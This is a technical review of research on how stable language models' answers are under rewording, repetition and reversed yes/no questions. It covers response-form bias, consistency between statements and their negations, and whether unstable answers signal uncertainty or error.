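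For several recent models, nobody outside the companies that made them can run such a test. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that GPT-5-series reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 doesn't either. Repeated answers from these models therefore always include some sampling noise.

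### How much more wording adds

Rewording a prompt usually changes more answers than repeating it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used a model at temperature zero to sort scientific questions into categories and measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Repeating the same prompt gave a kappa of 0.90 to 0.95 across two sets of categories. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning gave 0.68 for one set and 0.72 for the other. Replacing the category names with codes such as "L1", while keeping the definitions word for word, gave 0.57 and 0.55. The category names evidently affected the model's choices.

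Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, put 200 opinion questions, each with five paraphrases, to five models at temperature zero and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. In the most consistent models, about 91% of answers matched the majority answer for their question. For comparison, a model that tossed a coin between yes and no for each of five paraphrases would average 69%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.31 to 0.67 between answers to the original questions and answers to their paraphrases.

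Some of these contradictions may be reasonable. One original question asks whether higher education should be provided at no cost to students, and its paraphrase asks whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. Someone could think free tuition is fair but still oppose it as a policy. One of the two researchers checked the paraphrases, but a pair like this shows how hard it is to reword a question without changing its meaning.

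### A model of how wording pulls an answer

Huang avoids part of this problem by changing a single word. One form asks "Do you APPROVE" of an action and the other asks "Do you OPPOSE" it. Yes endorses the action on the "approve" form, and no endorses it on the "oppose" form. A pull toward the word "yes" therefore makes endorsement more likely on the "approve" form and less likely on the "oppose" form. Huang writes the two probabilities of endorsing the action as

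P(endorse, "approve" form) = σ((θ + m)/s)

P(endorse, "oppose" form) = σ((θ − m)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds into a probability. The stance θ is how far the model favors the action, on a scale from −1 to 1. The pull m is how far the form of the question pushes the answer, in the same units, with positive values pushing toward yes. The width s determines how sharply the answer switches as the stance passes the tie. In terms of log-odds, the form adds m/s on one version and subtracts it on the other.

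If the stance is 0.2, the width is 0.1 and there is no pull, the model endorses the action with probability 0.88 on both forms.

| Pull m | Endorses on "approve" form | Endorses on "oppose" form | Chance that one sampled answer to each will conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.998 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

With a pull of 0.1, the more probable answers both endorse the action: yes to "approve" and no to "oppose". With a pull of 0.4, the probability of yes is 0.998 for "approve" and 0.88 for "oppose". The model then contradicts itself with high confidence, and no one could detect the contradiction from either probability alone.

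The more probable answers conflict exactly when the pull is larger than the stance in absolute value, because only then do θ + m and θ − m have opposite signs. A small pull can flip the answer only when the question is close to a tie, while a large pull can flip an answer the model would otherwise be confident in. The width doesn't affect whether the more probable answers conflict, but it affects how sure the model looks. If the width in the last row were 1 instead of 0.1, the probabilities would be 0.65 and 0.45, so the answers would still conflict but both would be close to a tie.

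The two probabilities alone aren't enough to determine both the pull, m, and the width, s. The average of their log-odds gives θ/s and half the difference gives m/s, so doubling θ, m and s would leave both probabilities unchanged. Huang therefore needed a separate measurement of the stance, θ.

### Huang's experiment

Huang used 20 established moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying, redistribution and harming one person for the greater good. Each is a choice between the action with better consequences and the action that follows a moral rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different reasoning settings, answered 1,353,104 separate prompts at a temperature of one. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about a vet.

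Huang measured the stance without a yes/no question by asking for ratings of how acceptable each course of action was. The 24 kinds of rating question differed in the scale, its direction, the wording and the course to be rated. The stance is the average rating of one course minus the average rating of the other. Estimates from different wordings typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to 1, so the ratings also depend on the form of the question, but much less than some of the yes/no answers did.

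The lean of the yes/no answers is the probability of yes on the "approve" form minus the probability of no on the "oppose" form. It is zero if the model endorses the course of action equally often on both forms, 1 if it always answers yes and −1 if it always answers no. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning said no to almost everything, and its lean of −0.91 was the furthest from zero in the experiment.

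That prompt listed "yes" before "no", so a lean toward "no" could be a lean toward the last option. Huang also ran the prompts with "no" listed first. The average of the leans for the two orders is the effect of the word, and half the difference between them is the effect of position. For Sonnet 4.5, the word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21. The two effects added up to −0.91 when "yes" came first and partly cancelled when "no" came first, which implies a lean of −0.49.

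A serious objection to calling this a bias is that "approve" and "oppose" are not strict opposites, so someone with no view could honestly say no to both. Huang gives three reasons to doubt this explanation. When models stated a decision in their own words, they nearly always committed to one course. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to a tie on almost as many dilemmas as Sonnet 4.5, but its word effect was only −0.03. Sonnet 4.5's aversion to yes largely disappeared when letters replaced "yes" and "no". The comparison with letters is the most convincing, because a neutral respondent should reject both statements whatever the labels. The other evidence is weaker because a model may choose a course of action without approving of it.

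When a model answers "yes" or "no", we can't tell whether it prefers the word or the verdict. Huang therefore told models to answer "A" for yes and "B" for no, and swapped the letters, the printed order and the verb in every combination. A preference that follows the affirmative verdict across all eight versions can't come from a letter or a position. On the 11 dilemmas with enough usable answers, this verdict effect was only 0.04 for Sonnet 4.5, but the model now favored the letter B by about 0.40.

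GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its overall lean with yes and no was −0.08 and its word effect was −0.03, so it would have passed an ordinary test with reversed questions. But its verdict effect with letters was 0.42, the largest of any configuration, and Huang also found a positive effect with numerals, symbols and other labels. Since the words "yes" and "no" also carry a verdict, this preference should also appear in the ordinary test. Perhaps a bias against the word "yes" canceled it there, or perhaps the preference arises only when a label replaces the word.

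A second version of the experiment gives some reason for caution about the 0.42. Huang rewrote the whole question, instead of swapping one verb, so that "yes" endorsed the other course. Luna's verdict effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, depending on the labels, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, while a word effect of −0.29 appeared. Sonnet 4.5's word effect grew from −0.70 to −0.85. The size of a response-form bias, and sometimes its kind, therefore depends on both the model and how the experimenter reverses the question.

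#### Do the pulls explain individual contradictions?

The pattern across dilemmas fits the formula. A model with a strong stance on a dilemma usually endorsed the same course on both forms of the question, but its two answers could differ widely when it was close to a tie. A small average lean can therefore be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash had almost no average lean, but only three of its dilemmas were close enough to a tie for a moderate pull to matter. The fitted formula also estimated that it had a sizable pull toward "no", partly offset by a pull toward the first option. The fitted widths ranged from 0.03 to 0.95 even though every model ran at the same temperature, so the width doesn't just reflect temperature.

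Huang also tried to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas, using the pull and width from the original set and new ratings for the stance. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49. For position, the predicted effect was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. But the predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of only 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. The formula explains how a pull produces contradictions and roughly how strong the pull is on average, but it can't yet predict which question will flip.

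#### What reasoning and free text change

Reasoning reduced the largest leans. Sonnet 4.5's overall lean moved toward zero by 0.70 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.31. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place. Luna's verdict effect fell from 0.42 to 0.22 at high reasoning effort, but its overall lean stayed at about −0.08, so a simple reversed-question test would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4-mini's lean, however, rose from 0.01 to 0.19 at low effort and then fell to 0.11 at high effort. Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens on 96.5% of prompts.

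Huang's remedy is to have the model say in its own words what it would do, and have a different model classify the decision. The model committed to one course of action in 97.5% of 23,035 such replies, according to judges from two model families. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both classified, and never assigned opposite decisions. Across dilemmas, the decisions typically had a correlation of 0.87 with the stances from the ratings. The yes/no answers also correlated well with those stances once Huang averaged over the reversed forms. Free text is therefore a convenient way to avoid response-form bias, but a balanced set of yes/no questions can recover much the same stance.

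### Why some studies find a lean toward yes and others toward no

In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms and by adding mild or strong phrases that invite agreement. Many models said yes more often when these phrases were added, and antonyms were especially disruptive. Some of these tendencies were already present in models that had only learned to predict text, and later training didn't fully remove them.

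Huang's formula suggests why antonyms would cause more trouble than synonyms, even for a model that understands both. A synonym leaves the right answer unchanged, so a constant pull toward yes affects both versions in the same way and the answers still match. An antonym normally reverses the right answer, so the same pull favors the right answer to one version and the wrong answer to the other. A conflict alone doesn't prove that such a pull exists, since faulty reasoning could also produce yes to both of two reversed comparisons. Antonyms also have the same weakness as "approve" and "oppose" because both can be false, as "tall" and "short" are for a person of average height.

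Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports the opposite bias, toward "no". People tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, and Braun tested whether five models do the same on nine classification tasks with legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt offered two options, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. Other prompts asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether the model disagreed, and one used the wording "Don't you agree". In English, switching from the neutral prompt to a plain yes/no question increased rejections of the first option by 31% to 203%. Braun concluded that the models lean toward the word "no" even when it signals agreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

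The conclusion depends on the baseline. For the "disagree" prompts, Braun compared the number of noes with the number of times the model had picked the second option on the neutral prompt. But answering no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. GPT-4o picked the first option 63% of the time on the neutral prompt, so if it were consistent, it would have answered no to 63% of the "disagree" prompts, but it answered no to only 43%.

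Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions allow a more direct test. A consistent model should answer yes to either the "agree" or the "disagree" version of each question, regardless of its position on the clause, so its percentages of yes answers to the two versions should add up to about 100. Sampling noise alone wouldn't change that sum on average.

| Model | Yes to "Is this...?" | Yes to "Do you agree...?" | Yes to "Don't you agree...?" | Yes to "Do you disagree...?" | "Agree" plus "disagree" |
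|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 67% | 75% | 59% | 126% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 38% | 42% | 49% | 78% | 120% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% | 75% | 80% | 53% | 128% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 38% | 42% | 92% | 130% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% | 47% | 57% | 98% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned toward "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leaned at all. Llama-3.3-70B must have said yes to both versions of at least 30% of the questions. We can't tell from these totals whether the models favored the word "yes" or had trouble with the word "disagree", but the totals are evidence against a general lean toward "no".

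The same counts match what Takayama and colleagues report about phrases that seek agreement. All five models answered yes more often to "Do you agree" than to the plain question, and more often still to "Don't you agree". Braun points out that a yes to "Don't you agree" is ambiguous, since it can confirm either agreement or the lack of it. An earlier study used such phrases throughout with an older generation of models and found no consistent lean toward yes or no. Braun suspects that the ambiguity added noise.

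Studies disagree about whether models lean toward "yes" or "no" partly because they make different comparisons. A yes/no question can draw fewer endorsements than a choice between two named options, while adding "don't you agree" draws more, and the same model can show both effects. The rest of the disagreement comes from real differences between models. In Huang's experiment, which used the same prompts for every model, Sonnet 4.5 had a strong pull toward the word "no", and its successor, Sonnet 5, had the strongest pull toward "yes".

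## Do unstable answers coincide with high uncertainty?

Unstable answers usually coincide with high uncertainty in models trained to return probabilities for decisions. In general-purpose language models, the link is weaker and can depend on how the experimenter measures uncertainty. For models that reason before answering, there is very little evidence either way.

### How to avoid a guaranteed correlation

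Suppose an experimenter asks a model the same question ten times and gets six yeses and four noes. The entropy of those counts is 0.97 bits, and 24 of the 45 possible pairs of answers disagree. If the experimenter uses entropy to measure uncertainty and the share of disagreeing pairs to measure instability, the two will rise and fall together across questions, even if the answers are coin flips, because both are calculated from the same ten answers.

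Some definitions of confidence are based on how consistent a model's answers are. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) ran each question 20 times and defined confidence as one minus the normalized entropy of the answers. One measure Kissling and colleagues tried was the share of paraphrases that produced the chosen answer. Either measure may be a reasonable estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. But neither can show whether confident answers are stable, because a question with unstable answers has low confidence by definition.

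The experimenter therefore has to measure uncertainty with one wording and look for changed answers with others. Even then, sampling can create a link between uncertainty and changed answers, because when yes and no are almost equally probable, single sampled answers often disagree even if the wording has no effect. Comparing the more probable answer to each wording, or the probability of yes, is a better way to measure the effect of wording.

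With these precautions, a link between unstable answers and high uncertainty is likely but not certain. As in Huang's model, a rewording changes the more probable answer only if it shifts the log-odds past zero. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a version of this for image classifiers with any number of categories. It adds that measuring the shift on each image and finding that small shifts cause no flips cannot confirm the rule, because that result is guaranteed. An experiment can show how large the shifts are, and whether they are about the same for every question or much larger for some confident answers.

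### Li, He and Li's test of statements and negations

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether a system's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one, and whether they come closer to doing so when the system is confident. They tested two systems on 100 pairs of sentences from ChaosNLI and 60 biomedical research questions from PubMedQA. Each item has three possible labels. For a pair of sentences, the second may follow from the first (entailment), contradict it, or do neither (neutral). For each label they asked "Is it true that the label is X?" and "Is it true that the label is not X?", which makes 480 pairs of questions. The violation is how far the sum of the two probabilities of "yes" is from one.

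One of the systems was Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe. It returns a probability of yes instead of text, and TypeSafe says it was trained to give calibrated probabilities. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, with thinking mode turned off. For Qwen, Li and colleagues used the first-token readout and, separately, asked the model to state its probabilities.

Jev's average violation was 0.064, and Qwen's first-token violation was 0.293. Repeating the same questions would produce apparent violations of about 0.013 for Jev and 0.006 for Qwen, so run-to-run noise explains little of either model's violation.

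Li and colleagues then grouped the pairs by how far the yes-probability for the statement was from 0.5. Jev's results were consistent with contradictions coming from doubt. Its violation was 0.142 when the yes-probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, but 0.018 when it was at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Jev answered yes to both a statement and its negation in 31 pairs, 22 of them in the least confident group. It answered no to both in one pair.

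Qwen's results were less tidy:

| Qwen's yes-probability for the statement | Average violation | Pairs with "no" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.296 | 60% |
| 0.1 to 0.3, or 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.333 | 58% |
| At most 0.1, or at least 0.9 | 0.272 | 26% |

As confidence rises, the violation barely changes, but the share of contradictions falls by more than half. The two can behave differently because the violation measures how much probability is missing, while a contradiction depends on which side of 0.5 each probability falls.

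Suppose Qwen gives a statement a yes-probability of 0.40 and its negation 0.30. These should sum to one, so the violation is 0.30, and the more probable answer to both is no. If Qwen instead gives the statement 0.03 and the negation 0.70, the violation is almost the same, at 0.27, but the answers are no and yes, which are consistent. With the statement at 0.03, Qwen would answer no to both only if it gave the negation less than 0.5, when it should give 0.97. When the yes-probability for the statement is close to one, it cannot answer no to both.

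Users who only need a yes or no will see fewer contradictions when Qwen is confident, but those who use its probabilities in a calculation get no such benefit. Confident contradictions were also common. Qwen contradicted itself on 26% of the 264 pairs in the most confident group. That is about 69 pairs, roughly a third of the 196 in which it rejected both versions.

#### Why probabilities near zero and one can look consistent

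Jev's fall from 0.142 to 0.018 could be partly an effect of the probability scale. Suppose the negated wording always lowers the log-odds of yes by 1. If the statement has a yes-probability of 0.5, the negation should also have 0.5 but gets 0.27, a violation of 0.23. If the statement has 0.02, the negation should have 0.98 but gets 0.95, a violation of only 0.03. The second violation is about one-seventh as large, although the shift in log-odds is the same. A more confident system would therefore tend to score better even if the wording affected it just as much.

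The log-odds check removes this effect. For consistent answers, the log-odds of the statement and of its negation add up to zero. In both examples they add up to −1, which correctly shows an equal pull. Jev's confident answers were still more consistent on this scale, with its violation falling from 0.64 in the least confident group to 0.24 in the most confident.

Log-odds have the opposite weakness, because they magnify small differences near zero and one and are infinite at those two values. Before computing them, Li and colleagues raised any probability below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowered any above 0.99 to 0.99. After rounding, 18% of Qwen's answers were at one of these limits, compared with 0.5% of Jev's, so the choice of limit affects Qwen more. Qwen's log-odds violation was largest in its most confident group, at 2.64, but I would not read much into the exact figure. Moving the limits to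 0.05 and 0.95 reduced the overall difference between the two systems from 1.74 to 1.24.

A more convincing check compares the systems on the 253 pairs where they gave the statement similar probabilities. Jev's violation was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so a difference in confidence doesn't explain the gap.

#### What might cause Qwen's confident violations

A constant bias toward "no" would produce the same log-odds violation at every confidence level, but a smaller probability violation for confident answers. Qwen's probability violation hardly shrank as confidence rose, so the bias must have been stronger on some of the confident pairs. Many of those pairs had a yes-probability near zero for the statement and well below one for the negation. For the label "entailment", Qwen's average yes-probability was 0.11 for the statement and only 0.42 for its negation.

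The word "not" doesn't seem to be the main problem. Exactly one of three labels applies, so the yes-probability should average 0.33 for "the label is X" and 0.67 for "the label is not X". Qwen's averages were 0.24 and 0.50. When Li and colleagues replaced "not X" with the other two labels, as in "either Y or Z", the average fell from 0.50 to 0.43. Qwen's first token was biased against affirming that one of the other labels applies, even without "not" in the question. This looks more like response-form bias, or a failure to connect a label with its alternatives, than doubt about which label is right.

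#### What changes when the model states its probabilities

When Qwen stated its probabilities as numbers, its average violation fell to 0.122 and changed direction. The stated probabilities for a statement and its negation summed to 1.05 on average, compared with 0.74 for the first-token probabilities. Qwen accepted both versions in 47 pairs and rejected both in 10 when it stated its probabilities, but accepted both in 4 and rejected both in 196 with the first-token readout. The same model can therefore look biased toward yes or toward no on the same questions, depending on the readout.

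Some violations were also very large, despite the lower average. Qwen's 960 stated probabilities took only eight different values, and 70% of them were 0.05 or 0.95. A consistent pair sums to 1, as 0.05 and 0.95 do, but two answers of 0.95 sum to 1.90. Only 12% of Qwen's stated pairs were off by more than 0.1, compared with 19% for Jev, but Qwen's errors were much larger when they occurred. Values this coarse also make it hard to sort questions by confidence.

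#### Human disagreement and the limits of the study

Li and colleagues also compared violations with human disagreement, using the labels from 100 people that come with each ChaosNLI item. Qwen's first-token violations were larger on items where people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.45. For Jev the correlation was 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. Qwen's inconsistency followed human disagreement but not its own first-token confidence, and Jev's did the reverse. If human disagreement is a sign of ambiguity, Qwen's token probability may not have reflected some of the ambiguity that affected its answers. The comparison was exploratory and used 100 items.

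The study also covers only one version of Jev and one language model without reasoning, on two kinds of English text. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its complement summed almost exactly to one, so Qwen's results may not apply to stronger models. The study used only one negated wording and no paraphrases for comparison. For Jev, "not X" and "either Y or Z" differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the violation itself. Some of Jev's apparent trouble with negation may therefore be ordinary sensitivity to wording.

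Imel and Qi included the missing comparison with paraphrases in their study of three small open models. They built 24 artificial situations with exactly two possible outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and had the models state a probability for each outcome. The two probabilities should add up to 1, and their sum was off by two to ten times as much as the change caused by a paraphrase. In those models, at least, sensitivity to phrasing does not fully explain the inconsistency between a claim and its complement.

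### Earlier evidence that the two can come apart

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, plotted inconsistency against uncertainty for 28 language models. They wrote 687 moral scenarios in which one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as deciding whether to help a terminally ill mother die. They put each scenario to the models in six forms, combining three question templates with two orders of the actions. They sampled five answers per form for the clear scenarios and ten for the ambiguous ones.

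The study measured uncertainty as the average entropy of a model's answers within each question form, and inconsistency as the disagreement between its answers to different forms. Most models were certain on average, but only some of these were consistent. On the clear scenarios, three small OpenAI models (text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001) were certain but inconsistent, and their answers changed with the order of the actions and the question template. Small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain but consistent.

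This shows that a model can have either problem without the other, but the plot is limited evidence of how the two are related. For two possible actions, the two measures add up to the total entropy, which can't exceed one bit. Scherrer and colleagues counted a model as uncertain above 0.7 and as inconsistent above 0.4, so no model could have been both, since its total entropy would have had to exceed 1.1 bits.

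Small samples make the two measures even harder to separate. A model that answered by tossing a fair coin should have one bit of uncertainty and no inconsistency. With five answers per form, it would appear to have about 0.83 bits of uncertainty and 0.14 of inconsistency by chance. Each point on the plot is also an average over hundreds of scenarios, so the plot wouldn't show whether a model was uncertain about some scenarios and inconsistent on different ones.

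Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, came closer to testing this on individual questions. They tested models that answer questions about images, mostly with words other than yes or no. They measured the model's confidence on the original question, then counted how many of up to five rephrasings received the same answer. Questions with more agreement had a larger share of confident answers, but many low-confidence answers also stayed the same across all five rephrasings, and some confident answers changed. Khan and Fu concluded that confidence and consistency rank questions differently.

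Khan and Fu's rephrasings probably make the difference look larger than it is. A second model wrote them from the image and the first model's answer, without seeing the original question. For the answer "water", it produced "where is the surfboard?" and "what is the water called?" A model that answers those two questions differently isn't contradicting itself. Khan and Fu acknowledge that many of the questions were not true rephrasings. They mainly wanted to know whether consistency helps to find wrong answers, which doesn't require exact paraphrases.

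### What later studies found question by question

The clearest later result on yes/no questions comes from chest X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, asked a medical model, MedGemma-4B, whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. They computed the entropy of the first token on the original wording, then checked whether any of about five paraphrases changed the answer. On 861 questions, the entropy predicted which answers would flip with an AUROC of 0.82 (0.5 is chance). The AUROC was also 0.82 on a second set of X-rays, and 0.83 with a different model.

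Some of the paraphrases changed the meaning, for instance from "Is X present?" to "Can you rule out X?", so the answer should change. These accounted for only ten of the 114 questions that flipped, so removing them made almost no difference.

Uncertainty left many flips unexplained, however. When Sadanandan and Behzadan kept only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, the flip rate fell from 12.1% to 5.7%, so more than a third of the questions that flipped were among those the model was surer about. The model had also received extra training to make it accurate and consistent across paraphrases. Before this training, it changed its answer on 74% of questions while getting 79% of them right, and the 0.82 doesn't apply to that version. A high AUROC can also be misleading. A version of the second model without the extra training scored 0.95, but it answered yes to 90% of the questions,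 so it rarely flipped and the few flips were easy to spot.

Other recent studies find that answers flip most often when a model's top two answers are almost equally probable. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) made small and larger edits to French questions and counted how often six models' right answers became wrong. For all six, the rate was highest in the quarter of questions where the top two probabilities had been closest. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found the same pattern when it added irrelevant text to yes/no questions about images.

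The second of these experiments suggests why many uncertain answers stay the same. The irrelevant text changed the log-odds of yes from m to approximately am + b, where a stretches or shrinks them and b shifts them toward yes or no. If a is 0.8 and b is −0.8, a yes stays a yes only if its original log-odds were above 1, which is a yes-probability of 0.73. Weaker yes answers become no, but every no stays a no, however close to a tie it was. A weak yes and an equally weak no have the same entropy, so entropy can't predict these flips perfectly even if the same shift applies to every question.

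#### Decision models compared with language models

*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) measured how well confidence separates stable answers from fragile ones, which change when a question about a table is rewritten. For the decision models, a small shift that was nearly the same for every question accurately predicted the flip rates at every level of confidence. On two of the three tasks, these models' fragile answers had an average confidence of 0.54 to 0.66. Their stable answers averaged 0.76 to 0.90 when right and 0.67 to 0.86 when wrong. Confidence in these models is therefore a better indicator of whether an answer will stay the same after a rewrite than of whether it is correct.

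Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, had high average confidence in both its stable and unstable answers, between 0.85 and 1.00. This may partly reflect the probability scale, because averages near 1 can look similar despite large differences in log-odds. Still, checking for probabilities near 0.5 would have missed most of the model's unstable answers.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde found a similar link for decision models in a much larger experiment. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) covers 1.6 million decisions on tests of social bias, most of them multiple-choice questions asked twice with two options swapped. Eight of the 13 configurations reported a confidence, all of them decision models or language models trained to make decisions. In 79 of 82 comparisons, average confidence was lower on the questions where the swap changed the answer, typically by 0.19.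 Among seven of these models, none of the 454,372 decisions with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed when the researchers repeated the questions in a different sequence.

The results for decision models don't necessarily apply to chatbots. A confidence score from one prompt is useful only if it reflects doubt about the question rather than about the prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) argues that in language models it often doesn't, because prompts with the same meaning can produce very different distributions of answers. Sampling across paraphrases improved calibration without reducing accuracy, as one would expect if a single wording misses part of the uncertainty.

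### Why reasoning models are hard to test

Written reasoning inflates the probability of the answer token that follows it. Welch and colleagues asked a model to reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. After a single round, the probability of the answer was close to one, although the model wasn't becoming more accurate. The earlier text didn't need to contain the exact answer, as long as it supported the same conclusion. If nearly every answer has a probability close to one, that probability can't predict which answers will flip.

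Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested whether two reasoning models changed their answers, but had no measure of either model's confidence. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 40% to 67% of questions, depending on the category, when they swapped two options. With thinking off, it changed its choice on 18% to 27%. On a yes/no test, they asked whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second, then swapped the sentences. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-9B answered yes to essentially all 1,508 pairs in both orders.

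That is about as inconsistent as a model can be, but it doesn't look like uncertainty. If the model had been close to a tie between yes and no on most pairs, small differences between the pairs should have produced at least some "no" answers. A strong bias toward yes is more likely, although we can't be sure without a probability. Not all reasoning models behave this way. The other one, gpt-oss-20B, changed its choice on only 2.5% to 6.4% of the multiple-choice questions, and its answers on the yes/no test hardly depended on the order. Qwen3.5-9B also reached its 4,096-token limit on more than half of its calls, nearly always after it had given an answer, so it may not be typical.

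A proper test would run each wording many times and compare the shares of yes answers. If a reasoning model answers yes in 18 of 20 runs on one wording and 3 of 20 on another, the gap is much larger than chance would explain, so the model is giving contradictory answers with fairly low uncertainty on each wording. If it answers yes in 12 of 20 runs on one wording and 9 of 20 on the other, the difference is about what repeating the same wording would produce, and a near tie between yes and no is enough to explain it.

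## Does an unstable answer signal a wrong one?

In most studies, unstable answers are wrong much more often than stable ones. But many wrong answers are also stable, and the link between instability and error does little to explain why an answer changes.

### Why researchers look for errors instead of ignorance

An experimenter can't directly observe whether a model knows when Louise Farrenc was born, only check its answer, so studies of uncertainty usually test whether doubtful answers are wrong. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) formally states the assumption behind these studies. In one version, a right answer resembles the model's other answers to the same question more than a wrong answer does. The paper reports support for this across eight datasets of questions, summaries and database queries.

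Errors are still an imperfect measure of missing knowledge. A model that guesses on a yes/no question is right half the time. A model that has learned a false date answers wrongly without any sign of uncertainty, and one that has learned both dates correctly can still err by comparing them badly. If a question is ambiguous, the answer key may also mark a defensible answer wrong.

A model might know the answers to 40 of 100 yes/no questions and guess on the other 60, getting 30 of them right. Even if instability identifies every guess, its AUROC for errors is only 0.79, because half of the guesses are right. A second model might know 70 answers, guess on 20, again getting half right, and have learned a false answer to the last ten. Instability again identifies every guess, but the AUROC is 0.69. A modest AUROC therefore doesn't show that instability is a poor measure of guessing.

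For yes/no questions, a link between instability and error also follows from logic alone. If a question has a right answer and a model answers yes to one wording and no to an equivalent one, exactly one of those answers is wrong. Half the answers in conflicting pairs are therefore wrong, whatever caused the conflict. So instability predicts errors for any model whose matching answers are right more than half the time.

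When a model guesses at an open-ended question, such as someone's birth year, it may give five different wrong answers, and the variation shows that it is guessing. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a model that is always wrong is also perfectly consistent. Inconsistency may therefore not signal errors as well on yes/no questions as it does on open-ended ones.

### Repeating the question

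In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) gave four models each of 130 prompts five times at a temperature of 0.7. They computed the entropy of each set of five answers and checked whether the majority answer was right. Because they measured uncertainty by how much the repeated answers varied, the study can't show that this instability coincides with uncertainty measured in some other way. They also compared their entropy measure with semantic entropy, but acknowledge that the two are effectively the same calculation on these tasks.

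The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.51 to 0.77) because the model made few errors. By task, the AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on grade-school math and 0.96 on instructions such as listing three colors in a particular format. The 0.96 is less useful than it looks because the recorded "answer" for those instructions was whether the output complied, so a program had already marked every output right or wrong before anyone computed the entropy.

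When all five answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong in 40 of 421 cases, or 9.5%. When they didn't, it was wrong in 61 of 99, or 62%. Still, 40% of all the errors were in the stable group. Some of those answers may not have been very stable, since five matching answers are weak evidence of certainty.

### Changing the context or the wording

Small changes to a prompt may reveal fragile answers that repeating the same prompt does not. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without from each of 16 models. Their score is high when the two sets of answers have similar distributions. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones.

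| Test | Plain repetition | Paraphrases | Neutral context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| Common sense | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| High school statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| Short factual questions | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |
| Long factual answers | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| Writing code | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |

Neutral context did best on every test, but on statistics none of the methods was much better than chance. Paraphrases did slightly worse than plain repetition throughout. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because a model can change the meaning when it paraphrases.

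This score measures only disagreement between prompts, so apart from sampling noise, a model that answers yes or no with equal probability every time would score as well as one that is certain.

The poor result on statistics may reflect wrong answers that models give consistently. Wu and colleagues found a cluster of statistics questions with low accuracy and high stability, which they call "biased" and attribute to misconceptions that the models share. But "low" and "high" were relative to the medians over all six tests, so a question could fall into this group without most models getting it wrong.

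Faghih and colleagues removed random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math problems. Average accuracy on the paraphrases was usually within five percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, but results for individual questions changed far more. On up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording differed from the majority verdict across all wordings. In up to 47% of paraphrase sets, at least two wordings received different verdicts.

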